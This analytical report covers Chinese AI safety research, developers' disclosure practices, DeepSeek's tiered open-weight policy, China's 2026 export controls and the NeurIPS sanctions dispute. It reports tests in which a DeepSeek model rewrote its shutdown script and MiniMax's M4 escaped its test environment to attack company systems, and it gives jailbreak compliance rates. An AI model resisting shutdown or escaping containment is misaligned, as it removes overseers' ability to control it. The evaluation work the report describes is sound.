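If much of the Chinese work parallels Western work, Western researchers would gain fewer new ideas from cooperation than they might expect from the number of papers, but they would gain people who can check results. AI safety has many striking experiments that nobody has repeated, often on models that companies replaced within months. A second team with different models and funders could usefully repeat such experiments even if it contributed no original ideas.

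### Judging quality and influence

In 2024 Concordia AI tried to judge research quality by reputation. It found that 8 of the 11 key groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, or who ranked in the top 2 percent of their field by citations. But many of the honours were for work on subjects other than safety, and Concordia AI called the measures incomplete and slow to change.

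A better study would take a random sample of papers from the database, add Western papers on the same topics, remove the names and ask researchers from China and the West to rate them. It would cost little compared with most of the experiments in the sample. Citation counts would help if they excluded self-citations and citations from the same institution. The best test of a particular result would be a replication by people with no stake in the answer. Evaluation Faking is a good candidate because newer models should show the effect more strongly if the Fudan team is right.

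Lee judges that the people in China who study frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Zhou is a partial exception because he chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities for that year included the safety of agents.

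In the previous round of standards, an early technical document for China's basic security standard on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. But according to *AI Safety in China #21*, the drafters of the national standard removed the reference. It was still missing from the final version in April 2025, four months after the Fudan replication paper became public. A standard from Zhou's group that required developers to test for deception or self-replication would be better evidence of influence than another rise in the monthly count.

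## What Chinese developers do about safety when they release models

Chinese developers are largely free to decide whether to use this research. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who heads its AI governance institute, says Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. According to an interview that ChinAI summarises, the regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Outsiders rarely see either, so they have to judge a developer by what it publishes and by how its models do on other people's tests.

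### How many releases come with test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6 percent). Only nine models had such a result by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies could have run tests privately.

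Concordia AI found that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. That sounds much better than the SemiAnalysis figure, but the two are compatible because Concordia AI counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts releases. A company that has published one evaluation in five years is included in Concordia AI's five, even though SemiAnalysis would count all its other releases as lacking one. Half the industry has started publishing evaluations, but hardly any company does so routinely. If five companies had produced all 31 results, they would have published about six each.

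The 3.6 percent figure probably makes current practice look worse than it is. The review goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such results. It also seems to count small variants, which Chinese companies release in large numbers and which may be little more dangerous than the already tested models they are based on. A fairer figure would cover each company's flagship models from the past year and compare them with American ones.

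Having only nine results available by launch is harder to excuse. Results published later cannot help anyone decide whether to download the model on the first day, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model if the results are bad.

### What Chinese testers have found

In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute, tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When testers without expertise described a program in words and asked for the code, they got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In 9.5 percent of cases the code could have done real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.

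However, CAICT does not name the models in most of the results it reports. For example, it says only that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200 percent more harmful content under attack. Companies register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates afterwards, so anonymity probably helps to attract them. It also removes the public pressure that seems to have made Tencent and ByteDance repair their safeguards.

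Much of CAICT's other testing concerns *anquan* in its broader sense. With Ant Group, it examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases, which it called a "new type of content security risk". In another round of tests, all 15 models made things up more than 10 percent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT observes that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In July 2026, the authorities began building another safety benchmark, which will address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

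Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor deals only with severe harms. When it started in 2025, it followed 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets separate scores for capability and safety, and a risk index combines the two. A model can therefore have a low index because its safeguards are effective or because it isn't very capable. The method helps compare companies because developers' own reports use different tests. The two underlying scores are more informative than the index, which can hide why a model scores badly.

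In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found through its monitor that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. This is plausible because developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions and see the improvement on a benchmark within days, whereas loss of control is harder to measure and fix. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it had launched a new version of the monitor on 19 July, so changes in the tests or scoring may explain part of the rise.

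In the monitor, American models do better on safety than Chinese ones, and Concordia AI attributes most of the American lead to OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, comparing national averages is a poor way to judge a typical American developer.

In late November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would allow itself to be shut down. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 percent of trials with DeepSeek's filters active and in 40 percent without them. This kind of test cannot establish how often the model would resist in ordinary use. The 40 percent figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads an open-weight model, because the download does not include the filters.

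### American tests

The same problem affects comparisons by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. In September 2025 CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Most of those American models were available only through their developers' services, which may add protections of their own. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to DeepSeek as a measure of the care it takes on its own website, though it does show what a criminal can get from the models.

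CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 mainly show what the models can do. A model that gets further in a simulated network attack needs better safeguards, but Kimi K3's result does not show whether Moonshot had built any.

Chinese critics mostly question why Americans dwell on the risks of Chinese models. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the state-run Global Times that this kind of argument uses security as a tool and applies "a zero-sum logic" to risks that everyone faces. Ma (2026) quotes him in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, after describing people who "hype" the dangers of Chinese open models. Liu may be right about some of the Americans' motives, but tests by CAICT, a Chinese government institute, also found weak safeguards.

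### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the companies themselves. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. The experts included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing safety institute. Each expert graded the companies in six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades. The table compares the results for the three Chinese companies with those for Anthropic, which did best, and Elon Musk's xAI.

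| Area | Anthropic | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | F | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba get their best scores in the current harms category, which is based partly on benchmark results, and they score higher than Meta in it. They fail the risk assessment category, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review before release.

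The index allows a rough check of Concordia AI's claim about the American lead. The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33, so those two account for a little under half of the gap. Google DeepMind accounts for much of the rest. The two measures could differ, because Concordia AI scores how models behave and the index mostly grades what companies do and disclose. Both suggest that the company matters more than the country. The French company Mistral came last, and the American company xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

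A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would score badly on this index. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. They also credited it with building some safety research into its products.

Reviewers have been less sure how to judge companies that mainly follow government rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), they commended Chinese companies for practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. By July 2026, they attributed the companies' ratings largely to regulation rather than "independent safety leadership", and described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

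Chinese developers might reasonably object to that for the risks Chinese rules cover, because a binding rule can be worth more than a voluntary promise. The July reviewers themselves found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a red line. In November 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba endorsed China's regulatory framework, which they considered misunderstood. However, Chinese rules do not require regular tests for the severe harms that the index asks about.

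### Two sets of promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In these frameworks, they were to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what they would do if they could not keep a model below them. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

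Z.ai missed the deadline and still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from 2025, lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, and none of them is Chinese. The list includes G42, from the United Arab Emirates, so American companies were not the only ones to publish a framework.

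The commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are harder to check. The signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, agreed to set up safety teams and red-team their models. A company can do both without telling anyone, so the low number of published results does not prove that signatories broke their commitments, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which ones kept them. CAICT, which has a central role in these commitments, could fix this by asking each signatory which tests it ran on its latest flagship model and publishing the answers under the companies' names.

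### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published something close to what they asked for. Its 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The result decides how hard it is to release the weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe:

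| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same approval, plus documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines |

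DeepSeek classifies each risk area separately because a model that is behind on average could still be ahead in one dangerous skill. It will also test every model whose weights it plans to release without the filters that protect its online service. Testing this way matches how people will use the weights and would expose the kind of difference Concordia AI found in its shutdown test.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy is the best evidence so far that Chinese safety research reaches a leading developer. Its red-line categories refer to a risk management framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab wrote together. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; opening its strongest models will face stricter review"), notes that DeepSeek also separates a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so. Safety researchers make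 the same distinction, which matters because the two need different tests.

The policy's main weakness is that its tiers are relative. If Moonshot released a model better at planning cyberattacks than any other downloadable model, any DeepSeek model slightly worse at it would fall into L1 for cyberattacks. This makes sense for a single release, because a weaker model adds little danger when attackers can already get a stronger one. But if every developer used this rule, each new top model would make the next releases easier to approve. The red lines are meant to stop this drift, but DeepSeek requires the extra analysis against them only at L2 and above.

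Outsiders will also find the policy hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis for L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts attend only by invitation. DeepSeek does promise to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it released the model.

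Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a stronger check, which would give the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses existential risks. He concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

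### What other developers have begun to do

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, to make the model less dangerous before anyone could download it. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

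This suits open-weight models better than training them to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals does not get the missing knowledge back. But the effect was small compared with the progress between the two models. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot would not want to remove.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Concordia AI was already covering the release in early September, and *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the weights were public by late October. Delaying the weights gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model while it can still cut off their access, but this helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights if it finds a serious problem.

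MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of M4, its new flagship model, and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. The company explained that, in its own tests, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking and had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The model had also combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences afterwards.

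Few of the 857 releases in the SemiAnalysis review came with a disclosure as frank as MiniMax's. The disclosure is also good advertising, since it shows customers how capable the model is. Because only Chinese institutions can use the restricted abilities, foreign researchers will not be able to check what MiniMax found or whether the public version lacks those abilities.

ByteDance has set up a new safety department, which Concordia AI's newsletter covered in October. How much the department matters will depend on whether it can delay a launch. Most of these changes date from the second half of 2026, after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades, so those grades are already out of date for DeepSeek and perhaps for Z.ai.

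### The dispute over open weights

Chinese companies turned to open weights partly out of necessity. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's open Llama. Releasing their own weights later brought them attention, investment and talent. Webster adds that developers short of chips struggle to serve users while training the next model, and that people who download a model supply the chips to run it.

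The government has its own reasons to favor open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that they help China get around American limits on computing power, give domestic chipmakers a larger market and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. An analyst on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* said the state was weighing competitiveness against cybersecurity risks and its wish for control.

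China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to companies that offer a service to the public in China, and does not cover development without such a service. Regulators can make DeepSeek filter the answers in its app, and can hold a Chinese company responsible for an app it builds on somebody else's model. They have much less control over models that people abroad download and run, which Chinese rules were not designed to address.

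Regulating the service has some advantages. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and rules on services leave researchers free to experiment. They also work well for content control, because providers can update the filters whenever the list of forbidden topics changes. They work poorly against severe misuse, since a criminal who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack will not use a registered Chinese app if the unfiltered model is available. DeepSeek's testing of models without filters addresses this risk, which service rules largely miss.

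Chinese experts have described how open models could help criminals. In an essay on biosafety, Xiao Xi of Jilin University warned that models could make bioterrorism easier if users removed their safeguards. CAICT cited KawaiiGPT, a criminal tool that spread on GitHub in September 2025 and took under five minutes to install. ChinAI quotes a later analysis that found such tools "technically underwhelming". That was true of the 2025 tools, but the models available to criminals have improved greatly since.

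DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research, supports the economy and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It also points out that defenders can run open models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Much of the evidence supports DeepSeek on inspection, since CAICT, CAISI and AISI could all test Chinese models without asking permission. Defenders benefit too, but they don't always need the newest model on the day it appears. Delaying the release of the most dangerous abilities by a few months would keep much of the benefit, and DeepSeek and MiniMax are moving towards roughly this compromise.

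By July 2026, analysts expected the government to act. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported warnings that regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation thought Beijing might introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), which would treat models differently according to their risk. DeepSeek's three tiers could be an early version of this system, or an attempt to influence the government's tiers before it writes them.

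### The export controls of October 2026

The government made its first move through trade law on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 14 that companies could not export and 26 that would need a licence. According to EconoTimes, the controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Companies would also have to register some exports in advance while the ministries completed the list.

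AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the proposal covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an interface the developer controls. That exemption makes sense for safety, because a developer can monitor users of its interface and block them. It also makes sense for a government that wants to sell AI services abroad without giving away the technology. The other 17 entries on the list, in solar power and biomedicine, suggest that protecting Chinese industry was at least part of the purpose.

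In one of the two closest readings of the proposal, Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight models. In the other, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Developers have kept publishing weights since, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

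Their predictions depend on how officials apply the rules to public downloads. A licence normally covers a known recipient, but a company that posts its weights online does not know who will download them. If officials decide that posting weights counts as an export, a developer whose model is good at finding vulnerabilities would have to keep the weights private or remove the restricted abilities first. Moonshot and MiniMax have already done something like removing abilities before release. The controls could therefore make open models safer abroad, even if the ministries were thinking mainly about competition with the United States.

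They could also hinder safety research. Testing a model for dangerous cyber skills requires much the same technology as finding vulnerabilities. Shanghai AI Lab and its partners, for example, built PACEbench to test whether models can attack networks with several machines and real defences. None of the seven models they tested could get past those defences. If the ministries define vulnerability discovery broadly, Chinese researchers might need a licence to share the next version of such a test with a foreign colleague. An exemption for safety evaluations in the final list would prevent that with little disadvantage to China.

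## Conferences, journals and the 2026 dispute over NeurIPS

American sanctions rules have already interfered with research in the way China's export controls might. In March 2026 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, published a rule that would have excluded some of China's best-known AI companies. It withdrew the rule four days later, but the Chinese reaction lasted much longer.

### How a safety result becomes known

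Researchers usually post AI safety results first on arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review. They then submit the paper to a conference, because computer scientists, unlike most other scientists, generally value the big conferences above journals. The three most important in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They are slow by the standards of the field. NeurIPS closed submissions for 2026 on 6 May and opened on 6 December, by which time developers had replaced many of the models tested in the papers. Journals often take longer still, though a paper in *Nature* reaches scientists and officials who do not follow machine-learning conferences.

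Much Western safety work appears outside conferences and journals first. METR and Apollo Research publish evaluations on their own websites, as Anthropic does with much of its interpretability research. Independent researchers post on LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum, where readers' comments partly serve as peer review. Posts can describe failed experiments or dangers that nobody knows how to measure yet, which are hard to get past conference reviewers. But the commenters often share the author's assumptions, and researchers who don't read the forums may never hear of ideas that regular readers all know.

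### What counts for a Chinese academic

Few Chinese academics have a professional reason to write for such a forum. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (roughly, "IJCAI 2026 in review") reports that Chinese universities tie promotions and performance reviews directly to these classes. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list of CCF-recommended conferences, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, places both NeurIPS and ICML in class A. The CCF counts only full papers, so a workshop paper earns little credit, and a preprint or blog post has no class.

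This affects what people work on. A professor who spent a year on an argument about why future AI systems might deceive their makers would have little to show a promotion committee. A new benchmark, attack or defence comes with a table of scores and fits into the nine pages NeurIPS allows, which probably helps explain why so much Chinese safety research takes this form. Western academics are under similar pressure, but some of their colleagues work at non-profits whose funders accept blog posts as research.

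The same incentives discourage researchers from repeating other teams' experiments. NeurIPS now has separate tracks for reproducibility and position papers, and authors in the main track can label a paper "Negative Results", though the organisers warn that the bar will be high. Chinese researchers will probably use the separate tracks only if their universities give them credit for papers published there.

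### Chinese authors at the large conferences

Researchers in China are now the largest national group at NeurIPS. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment. They found that 41 percent of researchers with papers at the 2025 conference worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the figures were 27 and 46 percent.

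The study depends on career histories that researchers enter themselves, and it traced full histories for only about 10,000 of 25,677 authors. The shares would be wrong if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another. But a different analysis, by a tool called AI World, had a similar result. The Wire China cites its finding that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. The trend extends beyond machine learning. Corresponding authors in China wrote 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice their share in 2020.

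NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions and the group counted includes more than 25,000 authors, so Carnegie China's description of them as an elite is generous. The figures also cover all of machine learning, of which safety is a small part. They still show how much NeurIPS would lose if Chinese researchers left.

### The handbook of 23 March

NeurIPS released its 2026 handbook on 23 March, stating that the foundation behind the conference could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the problem arose because the handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool covering more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. The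 Treasury's database included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China read the rule as also excluding their collaborators, which would have affected university researchers who wrote papers with them.

On 25 March the CCF urged Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting to and reviewing for NeurIPS. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its catalogue unless the organisers promptly corrected the rule, according to Zhan's (2026) *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (roughly, "CAST and the China Computer Federation issue statements!"). The threat was probably more serious than the call for a boycott, because a NeurIPS paper would have lost value for every academic whose university uses the catalogue.

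The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated umbrella body for scientific societies, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Tang (2026) quotes similar criticism in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, CAST then stopped accepting applications for travel grants to NeurIPS 2026 and moved the money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for CAST projects.

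At least six researchers said publicly that they had turned down invitations to be NeurIPS area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend which papers to accept, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Objectors outside China included Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who announced that she would not review that year, although the rule did not apply to her. NeurIPS had 1,985 area chairs in 2025, so it could easily replace six. If most Chinese researchers had refused, replacing them would have been much harder, since conferences recruit their reviewers largely from their authors.

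NeurIPS backed down on 27 March, soon after CAST's statement, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations, and apologised. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) puts more weight on China's leverage. Both explanations can be true, because the link was probably a mistake and the prospect of losing so many authors and reviewers gave the organisers a strong reason to fix it within days.

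### What the sanctions lists forbid

The United States keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and their legal effects are very different. Three of them matter here:

| List | Kept by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Americans may not do business with anyone on it, which includes providing services |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Americans may not trade the companies' publicly traded securities |
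| Entity List | Commerce Department | Suppliers need a licence to send the organisation many American goods, software and technologies |

The Treasury's search tool covers both the SDN list and the military-industrial list. Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii are on the military-industrial list and the Entity List but not the SDN list. Neither listing stops an American organisation from reviewing or publishing their research. By linking to the search tool, NeurIPS in effect extended a ban on buying SenseTime's shares to reviewing its papers.

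The corrected rule applies only to the SDN list, which Baptista describes as often used against militants and drug traffickers. The list also includes Chinese names, about 873 by Tang's count. A summary accompanying Caixin's article wrongly says that Huawei and SenseTime are on the list. If they were, the reversal would not have helped either company.

Even the narrow rule may be stricter than necessary. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask the government's permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked for exemptions. The "Institutional Eligibility" section of its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) only refers readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines", although the Treasury keeps the SDN list. Holding the main meeting in Sydney does not avoid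 the sanctions, because they bind the foundation, which is in California.

A similar dispute in 2019 also ended in a reversal. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many of the main computing journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers, though they could still submit their own. Chinese scientists protested, and at least one resigned from IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the law required and lifted the ban within days of the protests. NeurIPS could have avoided a good deal of trouble by asking the Treasury the same question before it published the handbook.

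### After the reversal

The apology did not satisfy CAST. According to The Wire China, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers in April. It does not appear to have lifted its measures since. The CCF probably did not carry out its threat, which depended on NeurIPS leaving the rule in place. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists the 2026 conference in class A, with its May deadline, though the page may be out of date.

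CAST's measures apply only to its own travel funding and projects. Most Chinese grants for basic research come from the National Natural Science Foundation, and universities decide on promotions. CAST also said it would still recognise the influence of NeurIPS papers that China's national scientific societies had evaluated fairly. The CCF is one of those societies, so it could restore much of the credit that CAST took away.

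Fear may have kept more researchers away than the rules did. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors elsewhere had different priorities. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how their conferences could become more competitive.

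The number of accepted papers makes a large boycott very unlikely. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) counts 7,896 in the main track, 49 percent more than the 5,290 that NeurIPS gives for 2025. Suppose Chinese authors wrote two-fifths of the 2025 papers, in line with their share of authors. If they had all stayed away in 2026, everyone else would have needed about two and a half times as many accepted papers as the year before. Even if Chinese authors had only matched their 2025 total, everyone else's would have had to rise by more than 80 percent.

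A few hundred missing papers would not show up in that total, however, and Sokolov and Kogan do not break it down by country. NeurIPS may also have accepted a larger share of papers because it had three sites to fill. Submissions would be a better measure of what authors decided, but apparently no total for 2026 is public yet. They grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, about 18 percent a year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

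Attendance is even less informative. Sokolov and Kogan put it at about 35,000 across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris but don't say where people came from, and a Chinese author may have a paper accepted but lack a visa or travel grant. In August, NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, a "significant increase" on the year before. Its organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

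The CCF moved IJCAI, an older conference covering all of AI, from class A to class B, yet researchers in China sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60 percent of all submissions. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the CCF's classes on Chinese authors, which would also make the threat against NeurIPS look weaker. But Leiphone gives no Chinese total for the previous year, and many authors may have started their papers before they knew about the downgrade.

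### The language gap

Most Chinese safety papers are in English, but much of the discussion around them is in Chinese, including talks, news coverage, draft standards and arguments on social media. NeurIPS apologised in English on X, which China blocks. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on its organising committee, wrote on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

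Chinese groups follow English-language work closely because conference reviewers expect them to know it and because many of the models and benchmarks they use come from the United States. One Chinese company has gone further than most by having an AI agent write a daily report on American safety debates. By contrast, reviewers are unlikely to notice if a Western researcher ignores everything written in Chinese.

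Current AI models translate Chinese well enough for a reader to follow a technical argument, so language is no longer much of an excuse for not reading Chinese research. Knowing what to translate is harder, and most Western readers leave that choice to a few newsletters, such as those from Concordia AI and ChinAI, and miss what these don't cover. A Western laboratory could have an AI agent read Chinese technical sites and standards drafts every day for very little money, though the agent would still miss work that appears only on a slide at an event.

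AI can reduce the extra effort it takes Chinese authors to write in English. NeurIPS lets authors use language models for editing without disclosing it. But Sokolov and Kogan report that its track for position papers rejected 178 of 969 submissions without full review after a check for AI-written text. Such checks could be hardest on people arguing a case in their second language, though the figures don't show who wrote the rejected papers.

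### Signs of a lasting split

The other two big conferences, ICML and ICLR, are a good comparison because authors submitted to both before the dispute began. ICML's deadline was 28 January 2026, and ICLR met in April. If researchers in China made up a clearly smaller share of authors at NeurIPS 2026 than at those two, the dispute would be the most likely reason. Carnegie China could check this by repeating its study, because all three conferences use OpenReview, the website where it got its career histories.

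CAST's statement names only the 2026 conference, so its measures may lapse, and a dispute confined to one year would not amount to a split. The dispute would be more serious if CAST issued a similar statement about NeurIPS 2027, if the CCF removed the conference from its catalogue, or if the best Chinese safety papers began to appear at Chinese conferences instead.

The most worrying sign for safety research would be Chinese teams no longer posting preprints in English. A team that boycotts NeurIPS but still posts its paper misses out on recognition and the chance to meet people, but Western readers lose very little. If the team published only in Chinese, few Western readers would know the paper existed. Concordia AI could spot this change early by recording the language and venue of every paper in its database.

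## Joint papers, scientists' dialogues and the barriers to them

Joint papers are a better measure than citations of how close the two communities are. Anyone can read and cite a preprint, but writing one together requires two employers who allow it and two authors who don't expect to get into trouble.

### How often they write together

Researchers in China and the United States co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But researchers in the two countries publish so much that they would write many joint papers even if they were a little wary of each other.

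Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because some countries have many more joint papers than others. In 2021, Italian authors wrote 198 AI papers with French authors and Tunisian authors wrote only 52, but France accounted for 5 percent of Italy's joint papers and 15 percent of Tunisia's. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, corrected for this using nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, they generated random networks in which every country kept roughly its real number of partner countries and joint papers, but partnerships were assigned at random. They then measured how far each pair's real number of joint papers was above or below the random average.

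The number of US-Chinese papers grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further below what the model predicts. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Canada, Japan and a few others moved closer to both. Gallo and colleagues see two poles forming, but they also found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart from each other. These included the leading countries of the European Union, which are hardly rivals in the way China and the United States are. Some of the distance between China and the United States may therefore come from the size of their research output.

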